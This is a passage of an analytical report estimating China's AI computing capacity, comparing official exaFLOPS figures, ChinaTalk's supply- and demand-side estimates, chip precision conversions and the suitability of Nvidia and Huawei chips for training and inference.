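The 32-bit result is impossible because it exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e for the entire world. If the total were measured at 8-bit, the estimate would halve. The agency's label rules this out for the total as a whole, but some data-centre owners might have reported 8-bit speeds. If a fifth of the capacity was reported at 8-bit, the total would be 1.45 million H100e.

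Older Chinese plans used a different precision, so their figures can't be compared directly with 16-bit ones. A plan for 2025 translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for more than 300 exaFLOPS of computing power, 35% of it for AI. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 300 exaFLOPS target as a 32-bit figure, which makes the AI part about 105 exaFLOPS at 32 bits. An H100 is nearly 15 times as fast at 16 bits, so on H100s that equals about 1,550 exaFLOPS at 16 bits. This is nearly the same amount of hardware as the 1,590 exaFLOPS figure, although comparing 105 with 1,590 directly would suggest that China had beaten its target 15-fold. Some older chips gain less speed at 16 bits, so the plan may have meant less compute than this.

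### Why the Top500 list misleads

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, is an even worse match for these totals. It ranks machines by their scores on LINPACK, which tests how fast they solve a set of equations using 64-bit numbers, but AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has no AI chips. The two machines have similar LINPACK scores, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaFLOPS, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8 bits.

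Eagle reaches 29 exaFLOPS at 8 bits and about 14.5 at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is 26 times its Top500 score, so comparing China's 1,590 exaFLOPS with American Top500 scores would exaggerate China's position by a similar factor.

The list is also incomplete for both countries, because taking part is voluntary and a cloud company would have to take chips away from paying work to run LINPACK. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and sanctions. Since then, a country's rank has depended on its owners' willingness to report as well as on its hardware.

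### How the official total compares with analysts' estimates

The official total for the end of 2025, 1.6 million H100e, is about 8% of the world's AI compute. Wu Hequan gave a much higher share, 21%, for a broader kind of computing capacity.

ChinaTalk estimates that there were 1.8 million H100e in China on the same date, of which 452,000 were smuggled. Without the smuggled chips, the estimate is about 1.4 million, and the official total lies between the two figures. Data centres with smuggled chips may report their capacity without naming the chips, or may report nothing, so the official total can't be used to determine how much smuggling took place. But it makes a Chinese stock of 3 or 4 million H100e hard to believe, unless the government missed more compute than it counted.

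IDC publishes its own series with the Chinese server maker Inspur. Its forecast for 2026, reported by Global Times, is 2,576.5 exaFLOPS, 87.9% more than the year before, which implies about 1,370 exaFLOPS for 2025. If that figure is at 16-bit precision, as IDC's earlier figures were, it equals 1.4 million H100e, almost exactly ChinaTalk's total without smuggled chips. The match may be partly coincidence, since IDC and ChinaTalk do not necessarily count the same old or minor chips.

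The official series has changed quickly since the middle of 2025:

| Date | Source of the figure | ExaFLOPS | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | Industry ministry and data administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.4 million |
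| July 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | over 2,450 | 2.5 million |
| September 2026 | World Computing Conference, Hunan | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The June 2025 figure comes from Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's figure for June 2026, and the Internet Info Agency (2026) gives the institute's for the same date, which is 10% higher. The institute described its figure as a 50.9% increase since December, so the two bodies started from the same December total and must have counted the first half of 2026 differently. The July figure, from ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, fits the institute's count better than the ministry's. The September figure comes from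 the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

The official total doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by 802 exaFLOPS. That is about 810,000 H100e, or 90% of the Chinese-made AI compute that ChinaTalk counts up to the end of 2025. New chips alone probably do not explain the increase. The official figure for June 2025 was only 9% above IDC's estimate for the end of 2024, which suggests that the ministry was missing capacity then and counted some of it later. The ministry has since said that it can monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

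Growth in the first half of 2026 is easier to reconcile with other evidence. The ministry's total rose by 595 exaFLOPS, or about 600,000 H100e. IDC's shipment counts imply that Huawei and four smaller Chinese makers added between 360,000 and 510,000 H100e. If the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted were all as weak as the H20, they added another 100,000. The combined range of 460,000 to 610,000 just includes the official increase, though it would be higher if some of the Nvidia chips were smuggled H100s or better.

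The unexplained jump also affects the growth rate. China's capacity grew about 2.5-fold (146%) in the year to September 2026, matching the growth in the world's AI chip sales. But that year includes the end of 2025, when the ministry may have widened its count. From December to September, capacity grew at an annual rate of 1.9-fold. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year over the same months, China's share by location fell from 8% to about 6.6%.

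China's industry ministry has a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS for 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). If measured at 16-bit precision, this would be 9.9 million H100e, about half of what the whole world had at the end of 2025. Capacity would need to grow only about 1.4-fold a year from September 2026 to meet the target. The target would equal half as many H100e if officials switched to counting 8-bit operations, which the Ascend 950 and other new chips support.

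## How much compute China's workloads need: estimates from demand

An analyst can estimate China's compute needs from how much work its AI services do and how many chips that work requires. In April 2026 ChinaTalk did this and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, the same total as its count of chips. Different writers made the two estimates and did not compare numbers until both had finished. The demand-side estimate depends mostly on the assumed share of China's chips that are busy at any moment. ChinaTalk may have applied this assumption in a way that doubles the total.

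### From workloads to a stock of chips

ChinaTalk estimates that 237,000 H100e, running around the clock, could do all of China's inference. Real chips are not always busy, because traffic falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for peaks. ChinaTalk assumes that chips assigned to inference are working 55% of the time:

inference chips = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = about 431,000 H100e

Training comes in bursts, so for this part ChinaTalk adds up the chip-hours that developers use in a year. It starts from V3, a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported a training run of 2.788 million H800-hours. ChinaTalk raises that by half because it suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. It then estimates the training done by five large companies, ten mid-sized developers and five state or military-linked bodies, and adds video models, image models and driving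 simulation. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 runs of V3's adjusted size. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, then:

usable hours per chip = 8,760 ÷ 3 × 0.80 = 2,336

training chips = 298 million ÷ 2,336 = about 128,000 H100e

The two pools add up to about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk treats as the smallest stock that could do the work. To get from there to everything China has, it divides by a whole-fleet utilisation of 20%. This is the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing something at a given moment:

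total stock = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = about 2.8 million H100e

### What the inference load consists of

The published figures allow a partial breakdown of the 237,000 H100e. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Use | H100e running continuously | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 50,000 | 21% |
| Surveillance, military-related, industrial and other uses | 45,000 | 19% |
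| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| Casual users | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Regular chatbot users, video generation, users abroad and the rest | 111,000 | 47% |

ChinaTalk's estimate for business customers starts with American data. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that around 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At those minimums, they used 290 trillion tokens a year, or 33 billion an hour. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, which gives about 41,000 H100e for OpenAI. It adds other American suppliers largely by guesswork, then puts China at 40% of the US total because Chinese firms have built AI less deeply into their software. This gives 50,000 H100e for China, though ChinaTalk thinks anything from 20,000 to 70,000 is possible.

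Surveillance and military use are the hardest to estimate. China has 600–700 million surveillance cameras, but small chips near the cameras may do much of the analysis instead of data centres. Military use leaves almost no public record. Recommendation systems for apps such as Douyin and Taobao also run partly on specialised chips.

Any error in the inference load is multiplied by 9.1 in the final total, because the estimate divides the load by two utilisation rates (1 ÷ 0.55 ÷ 0.20). The 75,000 H100e for surveillance, recommendation and similar uses therefore accounts for about 680,000 of the 2.8 million H100e total. If some of that work runs on chips that the supply-side count leaves out, the demand and supply totals do not cover the same hardware.

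### How much the utilisation rates matter

ChinaTalk considers 40–70% plausible for inference chips and 10–30% for the whole fleet. Changing only the whole-fleet rate gives 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Changing both rates widens the range further:

| Whole-fleet utilisation | Inference chips 40% busy | 55% busy | 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 million | 5.6 million | 4.7 million |
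| 20% | 3.6 million | 2.8 million | 2.3 million |
| 30% | 2.4 million | 1.9 million | 1.6 million |

By comparison, the whole range for business customers, from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e, only moves the total between 2.5 million and 3.0 million.

ChinaTalk warns that changing the whole-fleet utilization rate by one percentage point moves the estimated total by roughly 186,000 H100e, which is the average between rates of 10% and 30%. The change is about 140,000 H100e per point near 20%, but 500,000 between 10% and 11%, so the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed rate if most chips are idle.

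The 20% rate comes from conversations and from ranges others have proposed. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, China had a glut of AI chips in 2024 because many companies that had rushed to build models in 2023 stopped training new ones, and inference could not use up the spare capacity. Observers at the time expected the surplus to end in mid-2025, so the 20% rate may describe 2024 better than the end of 2025.

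China's industry ministry reports a much higher rate, putting the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4% at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Xinhua does not define the rate, which covers computing facilities in general. It may measure how much capacity is switched on or rented out, which is a poor guide to how heavily the chips are used. The figure can't simply replace the 20%, but it fits poorly with a national fleet that is mostly in storage or transit.

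### Idle chips may count twice

Dividing ChinaTalk's 558,000 H100e by a utilisation rate of 20% counts some idle time twice. The total stock equals the number of chips actually working divided by the utilisation rate, but the 558,000 also includes idle capacity, since its inference chips are idle 45% of the time and its training chips work only 2,336 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Whole-fleet utilisation, as ChinaTalk defines it, already accounts for training hardware that sits idle between runs.

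To avoid this, the training work has to be spread over the whole year:

average training load = 298 million ÷ 8,760 = about 34,000 H100e

total stock = (237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 1.4 million H100e

This is half of ChinaTalk's result. At 10% utilisation the total would be 2.7 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 0.9 million. If 271,000 H100e are in use out of a stock of 2.8 million, utilisation is 9.7%, slightly below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

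The original calculation would be consistent if the 20% meant the share of chips that companies have put into service, busy or not. But four-fifths of China's compute would then be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 80%, were running at the end of 2025. If China had also put 80% of its chips into service, the workloads would imply a stock of only about 700,000 H100e. That is less than Huawei's chips and China's legal imports combined, which suggests that ChinaTalk's workload estimate is too low, that its 55% is too high, or that many Chinese chips were idle.

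Estimates that use separate pools for training and inference can also count the same chip twice. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an early 2025 note on how the company serves its models, describes using all of its nodes (servers with eight chips each) for inference at busy times and moving some to research and training at night. ChinaTalk's estimate can therefore count one chip as spare capacity in its inference pool and as a working chip in its training pool.

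ChinaTalk's projections for the end of 2026 have a similar problem. ChinaTalk calculated that China would need about 5 million H100e if inference doubled, 11 million if inference grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold, though it considered the highest figure unlikely. These projections assume that utilisation of the whole fleet stays at 20%, so the number of idle chips grows as fast as demand. Companies would more likely use their idle chips first. If inference grew fivefold and training stayed the same, the two would keep about 1.2 million H100e busy, or 44% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China already has.

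### How many tokens a chip can serve

The conversion from tokens to chips is the other weak part of the method. DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for one full day, from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, for all users of its website, app and paid interface. On average this took 226.75 nodes, or 1,814 H800 chips. An H800 counts as one H100e, so:

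tokens per H100e-hour = 776 billion ÷ (1,814 × 24) = about 17.8 million

DeepSeek's rate is 22 times ChinaTalk's 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, partly because it includes cached input. When a user sends a follow-up question, DeepSeek reads back stored results from the earlier conversation instead of processing it again. Cached tokens made up 342 billion, or 56%, of the input tokens. Without them, the rate is about 10 million, still 12 times ChinaTalk's. Even the output tokens alone come to 3.9 million per chip-hour.

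The number of tokens a chip processes per second also depends heavily on the speed users expect. A chip serves many people at once, and as more people share it, its total output rises but each person waits longer. DeepSeek's users received 20–22 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measured 74 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output, when each user received 50 a second, and up to 1,376 across all the settings it tested. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measured 982 tokens a second per chip when each user received 50, and up to 2,965 across all settings.

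| Source of the rate | Tokens counted | Million tokens per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's assumption | Not specified | 0.8 |
| SemiAnalysis, H100, 50 tokens a second per user | Input and output | 0.27 |
| SemiAnalysis, H100, best result | Input and output | 5.0 |
| SemiAnalysis, H200, 50 tokens a second per user | Input and output | 3.5 |
| SemiAnalysis, H200, best result | Input and output | 10.7 |
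| DeepSeek, H800, one day of real traffic | Input and output | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek, the same day | Input and output, without cached input | 10.0 |

ChinaTalk's rate is within the range SemiAnalysis measured for the H100, so it could be right for a service that answers quickly or runs a more demanding model. But many Chinese services run DeepSeek's models or similar ones. DeepSeek's models need little compute to run because they use only 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains. For China, 0.8 million therefore looks much too low.

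Chinese chips do not seem to change this. The same paper converts DeepSeek's results to 1,850 output tokens a second for each H800 generating answers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 for each Ascend 910C, which counts as only 0.77 H100e. But Huawei's figure is the maximum from a test of its own system, while DeepSeek's is an average over a day of real use.

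Converting chips to H100e also understates the inference capacity of chips with fast memory. If an H20 serves users as quickly as an H100, which ChinaTalk thinks possible, China's 1.5 million H20s could handle the whole inference load while running only 16% of the time. In the supply-side count, those H20s equal only 224,000 H100e.

### Casual users

ChinaTalk cites an official survey that found 602 million users of generative AI in China in December 2025, a count that includes anyone who had used it at least once. ChinaTalk estimates that 175–240 million of them are regular users and about 300 million are casual users, who send a few short queries a day. Assuming each casual user uses 1,000 tokens a day, it estimates that they need about 1,000 H100e in total, less than 1% of all inference compute.

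At ChinaTalk's own rate the answer is different:

300 million × 1,000 ÷ 24 = 12.5 billion tokens an hour

12.5 billion ÷ 0.8 million = about 15,600 H100e

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,000 H100e for casual users requires a rate of 12.5 million tokens per chip-hour. ChinaTalk may have used a faster rate for casual users in its full method, which it published separately, but the article gives only the rate of 0.8 million. A rate of 12.5 million is plausible, since DeepSeek's figures would give between 700 and 1,250 H100e. But ChinaTalk appears to apply very different rates to casual and business users. At 12.5 million, the same business traffic would need about 3,200 H100e instead of 50,000.

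The mismatch also affects ChinaTalk's claim that one business customer using a trillion tokens a year needs more compute than tens of millions of casual users. Such a customer uses 2.7 billion tokens a day, as many as 2.7 million casual users. It needs as much compute as 43 million casual users only if both of ChinaTalk's rates are right.

An estimate of 1,000 tokens a day per casual user may also be too low. In People's Daily's *Tiny tokens, big market*, Wu Di of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, says that even simple tasks can take a few thousand tokens. At 5,000 tokens a day each, casual users would need between 3,500 and 6,300 H100e at DeepSeek's rates, still less than 3% of ChinaTalk's inference load. ChinaTalk's conclusion that casual chat takes little compute therefore still holds, although its figures don't agree with one another. The number of users is growing too slowly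 to change this. Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports more than 700 million users by the end of June.

### Checking against official token counts

ChinaTalk's calculation does not use the national token totals that China's government publishes. The head of the National Data Administration said that daily use had reached 100 trillion tokens by the end of 2025 and passed 140 trillion in March 2026 (Zhang 2026, *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*). If each of the 237,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate processed 0.8 million tokens an hour, together they would handle only 4.6 trillion a day. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out this conflict and calculated that 140 trillion a day would require 7.3 million H100e.

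The official numbers for 2025 lead to very different needs depending on the rate:

| Tokens per H100e-hour | H100e needed for 100 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 0.8 million (ChinaTalk) | 5.2 million |
| 5.0 million (best SemiAnalysis result for the H100) | 840,000 |
| 10.0 million (DeepSeek, without cached input) | 420,000 |
| 17.8 million (DeepSeek, all tokens) | 234,000 |

At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, China would have needed nearly twice its estimated total stock, even with every chip running constantly. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that the daily count had passed 500 trillion tokens by June 2026. Serving that many at the same rate would take 26 million H100e, more than the whole world had six months earlier. Either the official counts are far too high or the typical Chinese token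 takes much less compute than ChinaTalk assumes.

Zhang notes that no independent data were available to verify the token counts, and they may include cached input, which takes little compute to process. They may also include video tokens, which are not comparable with text tokens. Generating a one-minute video takes more than a million tokens, which is what 1,000 casual users consume in a day in ChinaTalk's estimate.

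The 234,000 H100e in the last row almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's estimate of the inference load, but the match is weak evidence for either figure. ChinaTalk's figure includes recommendation and surveillance systems, and much of their work may not appear in token counts. Few companies can serve users as efficiently as DeepSeek. If the official counts are roughly right, ChinaTalk used too few tokens and too slow a rate, and the two errors happened to cancel out.

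### What the agreement with the chip count is worth

In the supply-side article, ChinaTalk suggests that the matching totals mean it "may be on the right track". According to the demand-side article, both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The second view is more accurate, because the demand-side total would also have fallen within the supply-side range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e under different assumptions. A whole-fleet rate of 15% would have given 3.7 million, and a rate of 25% would have given 2.2 million.

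The totals also cover different sets of chips. ChinaTalk applies its 20% to the chips that China has purchased, but the supply-side count of 2.8 million includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese firms only rent. Without them, the count is about 1.8 million. The demand estimate without the double allowance for idle time, 1.4 million, rises to 1.8 million at a whole-fleet rate of 15%. The two estimates would then match again, but there is as little evidence for 15% as for 20%.

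The demand-side estimate is more useful as a lower limit. If Chinese workloads keep 271,000 H100e busy on average, China must have at least that much compute and, allowing for normal gaps in use, probably much more. Demand cannot set an upper limit, because idle chips produce no tokens. To estimate the total from demand, analysts would need to measure how much of their fleets Chinese companies use. DeepSeek's note gives one such measurement, an average serving load equal to 82% of the peak, but it covers only one company on one day.

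## Why installed chips are not all usable for training

Analysts disagree on how many AI chips the United States and China have, but neither country could use all of its chips to train a leading model. Some chips have not yet been switched on in a data centre. Others do arithmetic too slowly, are in groups too small for a large training run, or depend on software that wastes much of their speed. Most of these losses are larger for China, but the United States may lose more from delays in switching chips on.

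### The delay between sale and use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's AI compute had been sold but not yet installed in data centres. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Between 20% and 40% was therefore idle.

CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in May 2025 that installing servers took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives the servers, so the full delay between sale and use is longer than the installation time. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes a delay of four months between a chip's sale and its use at Huawei's Horinger campus. One building there, with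 room for about 23,000 H100e, looked complete but had apparently not started running by September 2026.

A delay in installing chips leaves a larger share of them idle when the stock is growing faster. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's chip sales have, a four-month delay leaves 26% of it idle. China's official capacity grew at a rate of 1.9-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026, and at that pace the same delay leaves 19% idle. Delay does not widen the gap between the two countries unless Chinese firms install chips much more slowly than American firms.

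Estimates of compute that start from buildings should be reduced to account for empty racks, but estimates that start from chip sales should not, because an empty rack contains no chips. Racks in the development zone around Horinger were reportedly about 76% full. The campus's four AI buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of servers, according to Cottier and Bye, so at 76% occupancy they would use about 217 megawatts.

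### Why training and inference need different chips

In training, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and uses them on thousands of tokens before reading them again. It therefore spends most of its time on arithmetic. The chips must combine their results before the next step, so the speed of the links between them also matters.

In decode, when the model writes its answer, the chips produce one token at a time for each user and have to reread the parameters every time. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example in which 20 H100s run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token:

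arithmetic: 3.2 trillion operations = about 0.05 milliseconds

memory: 1.6 terabytes ÷ 60 terabytes a second = about 27 milliseconds

The arithmetic units would work only 0.2% of the time. The example assumes a higher speed than the H100's rated 1,979 trillion operations a second, but at the rated speed the share would still be 0.3%.

Serving many users at once makes decode less dependent on memory bandwidth, because the users share each reading of the parameters. With about 330 users, an H100 running at its rated speed would spend as long on arithmetic as on reading memory. But the chips have to read each user's conversation from memory separately, so long conversations keep decode dependent on memory bandwidth even when a service is busy.

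The table compares five chips, using specifications from Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

| Chip | Arithmetic, H100e | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Link speed, terabytes a second | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | – | 4.2 |
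| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

The B300 has about 3.3 times the arithmetic speed of the 910C and 2.5 times its memory bandwidth. It has about 5 times the arithmetic speed of the newer 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth. The 950DT's links are at least as fast as the B300's, so link speed does not explain why the 950DT is weaker at training.

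The gap also depends on how many bits each number in the calculation uses. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C does not support (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). The 910C does about 760 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, while the B300 does about 4,950 trillion at 8 bits. If a developer had to use 16 bits on the 910C and could use 8 on the B300, the B300 would be about 6.5 times as fast. H100e does not capture this difference because it compares the 910C and the H100 at 16 bits.

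Some published comparisons make the gap look even wider. Tom's Hardware lists the B300 at 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice the speed that 2.5 H100e implies. The higher figure probably assumes the chip can skip some calculations, which most training runs don't allow.

The H20 is the clearest example of a chip that suits inference better than training. A developer would have to link nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, but a single H20 may match an H100 in decode, the stage of inference that generates output.

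ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, which is hard to reconcile with the specifications. Huawei has reported reaching about 30% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic speed in a large training run. At that rate, a 910C delivers 0.23 H100e, more than an H20 could deliver at full speed.

DeepSeek's own measurements suggest that decode speed depends more on a chip's bandwidth than on its arithmetic speed. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) describes two hours of data that DeepSeek published on 1 December 2026 from its V4.1 Flash service. In decode, each Huawei 950DT produced 42% as many tokens as a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That gap of 2.4 to 1 is much closer to the twofold difference in bandwidth than to the fivefold difference in arithmetic. Nobody outside DeepSeek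 has verified the data, and DeepSeek had tuned its software for the Huawei chips, so other companies may see a wider gap.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) proposes the Inference Performance Index, a measure for inference that, unlike H100e, accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index is an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when the users are AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly.

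The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the test workload, in which each request combines about 1,000 new tokens with 262,000 tokens of earlier context that the chip has already processed and stored. Such requests need little new arithmetic but a lot of fast memory. On this measure, one GB300 (the B300 as Nvidia sells it in large rack systems) is worth eight H200s, compared with only 2.5 in H100e.

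The index therefore gives Nvidia's newest chips more weight than peak compute does. Blackwell chips accounted for about 50% of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for serving agents.

For China the effect depends on the chip:

- An H200 falls from 40% of a GB300 in H100e to about 12% on the index. Older H100-class chips, including those that smugglers brought into China, probably fall at least as far.
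- An H20 has only 6% of a GB300's arithmetic speed. If it served agents as well as an H200, which is probably the most it could do, it would rise to about 12%.
- A 950DT has 20% of a GB300's arithmetic speed, but Cunningham estimates that it delivers 30–34% as much inference.

The chips that China bought legally or made itself were 6.8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they performed like the average non-Blackwell chip, they would provide about 3.7% of the world's capacity for agents. This estimate is rough because the Blackwell shares date from mid-2026. It may be too low, because H20s have more memory bandwidth relative to their computing power than most chips. It may also be too high, because Google's seventh-generation TPUs provide about half of the non-Blackwell capacity and raise the average.

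Older chips are not necessarily better used for inference than for training. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese firms using H200s could match the top American supercomputers at a cost premium of about 50% for training, but 1–5x for inference. An H200 may therefore compare better with a Blackwell in training than in inference. Regardless of age, chips are better suited to inference when they have high memory bandwidth relative to their computing speed, as the H20 and the 950DT do.

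The index doesn't account for the quality of a chip's software. In a check with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Ascend chips might fall further short because their software is less mature.

### Why scattered or mixed chips cannot join one run

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. The chips exchange results at every step, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole run. A hundred sites with 500 chips each have 50,000 chips in total, but the connections between sites would slow a run spread across them, because they carry far less data than the cables inside a single data centre.

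Few Chinese sites are large by American standards. Horinger had about 81,000 H100e running in August 2026, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed it. They think the Horinger campus probably serves many customers, so a single developer might not be able to use all of it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic already had about 500,000 H100e of Amazon's chips on one campus in Indiana at the end of 2025.

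China's chips are further divided among different owners. ChinaTalk argues that to make up for weaker hardware, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American lab does, which is difficult while they compete with one another.

Combining different makes of chip in one run is also inefficient. If a developer gave equal shares of the work to a B300 and a 910C, the B300 would finish in 30% of the time the 910C needed, then sit idle. Engineers can give the faster chip more work, but different makes also use different software, communication systems and number formats. Platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can send separate jobs to different makes, but Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several of them.

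This makes chips from China's smaller makers, which total about 204,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count, less useful for training. They can still run experiments, evaluations and services, which leaves more Huawei chips free for a large training run.

### Huawei's large systems and their software

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so that any chip can exchange data directly with any other. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwells. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimated that Huawei's system has almost twice the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

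It also uses 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. The 384 chips fill 12 racks, and the switches that connect them fill another four. The links need 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light. Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel and colleagues consider the extra power a drawback but not an obstacle in China, which has plenty of electricity.

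A CloudMatrix 384 provides about 300 H100e. A run with 50,000 chips would need 130 of these systems and a network to join them. The system's large pool of fast memory is more immediately useful for inference. Cunningham considers the system about the right size for serving a model as large as DeepSeek's V4. Huawei plans systems with 8,192 chips, but Somala and Bye note that it cannot give thousands of chips full-speed links to one another, so nearby chips will have faster connections than distant ones.

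Software determines how much of this hardware a developer can use. Epoch AI considers CANN, which turns a model's code into instructions for Ascend chips, far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. Huawei reported 30% utilisation in a carefully tuned training run on roughly 6,000 Ascends. It has also claimed 70% fewer daily training failures and 1.5 times better utilisation, but gave no baseline for either.

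Cunningham allows for these losses and estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training as a 910C or a 950DT. The GB300 is only 3.3 times as fast as the 910C at arithmetic, so the remaining factor of 2.4 to 3 comes from software, communication, failures and number formats. If that factor applied to all of Huawei's chips, its roughly 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025 would do as much training as Blackwell chips totalling 230,000 to 290,000 H100e. The estimate comes from a model rather than a test, and it is coarse because it applies the same range to two chips with quite different speeds.

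Software for Ascend chips is improving. Along with its December data, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s. According to Freedom Bunker, Deutsche Bank analysts expect other Chinese developers to reuse the code, but only for inference. They think large-scale pre-training still requires leading-edge chips abroad.

### Models that companies say they trained on Chinese chips

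Claims about training on Ascends often omit the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and tens of thousands of chips may work together for weeks. Post-training then refines the model, and much of it runs on smaller groups of chips.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei said in its announcement that Ascends had been used for the pre-training. In a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells.

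Cunningham thinks that fleet could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but this is not evidence that it pre-trained V4. He estimates that pre-training a model like Kimi K3 takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days. At that rate, 16,000 of them would need about 150 days and could not serve users in the meantime. A cluster of 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days.

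Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, has made a stronger claim. It said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the work. With Meituan's figure of 35 trillion training tokens, a standard approximation gives:

operations = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 1.0 × 10²⁵

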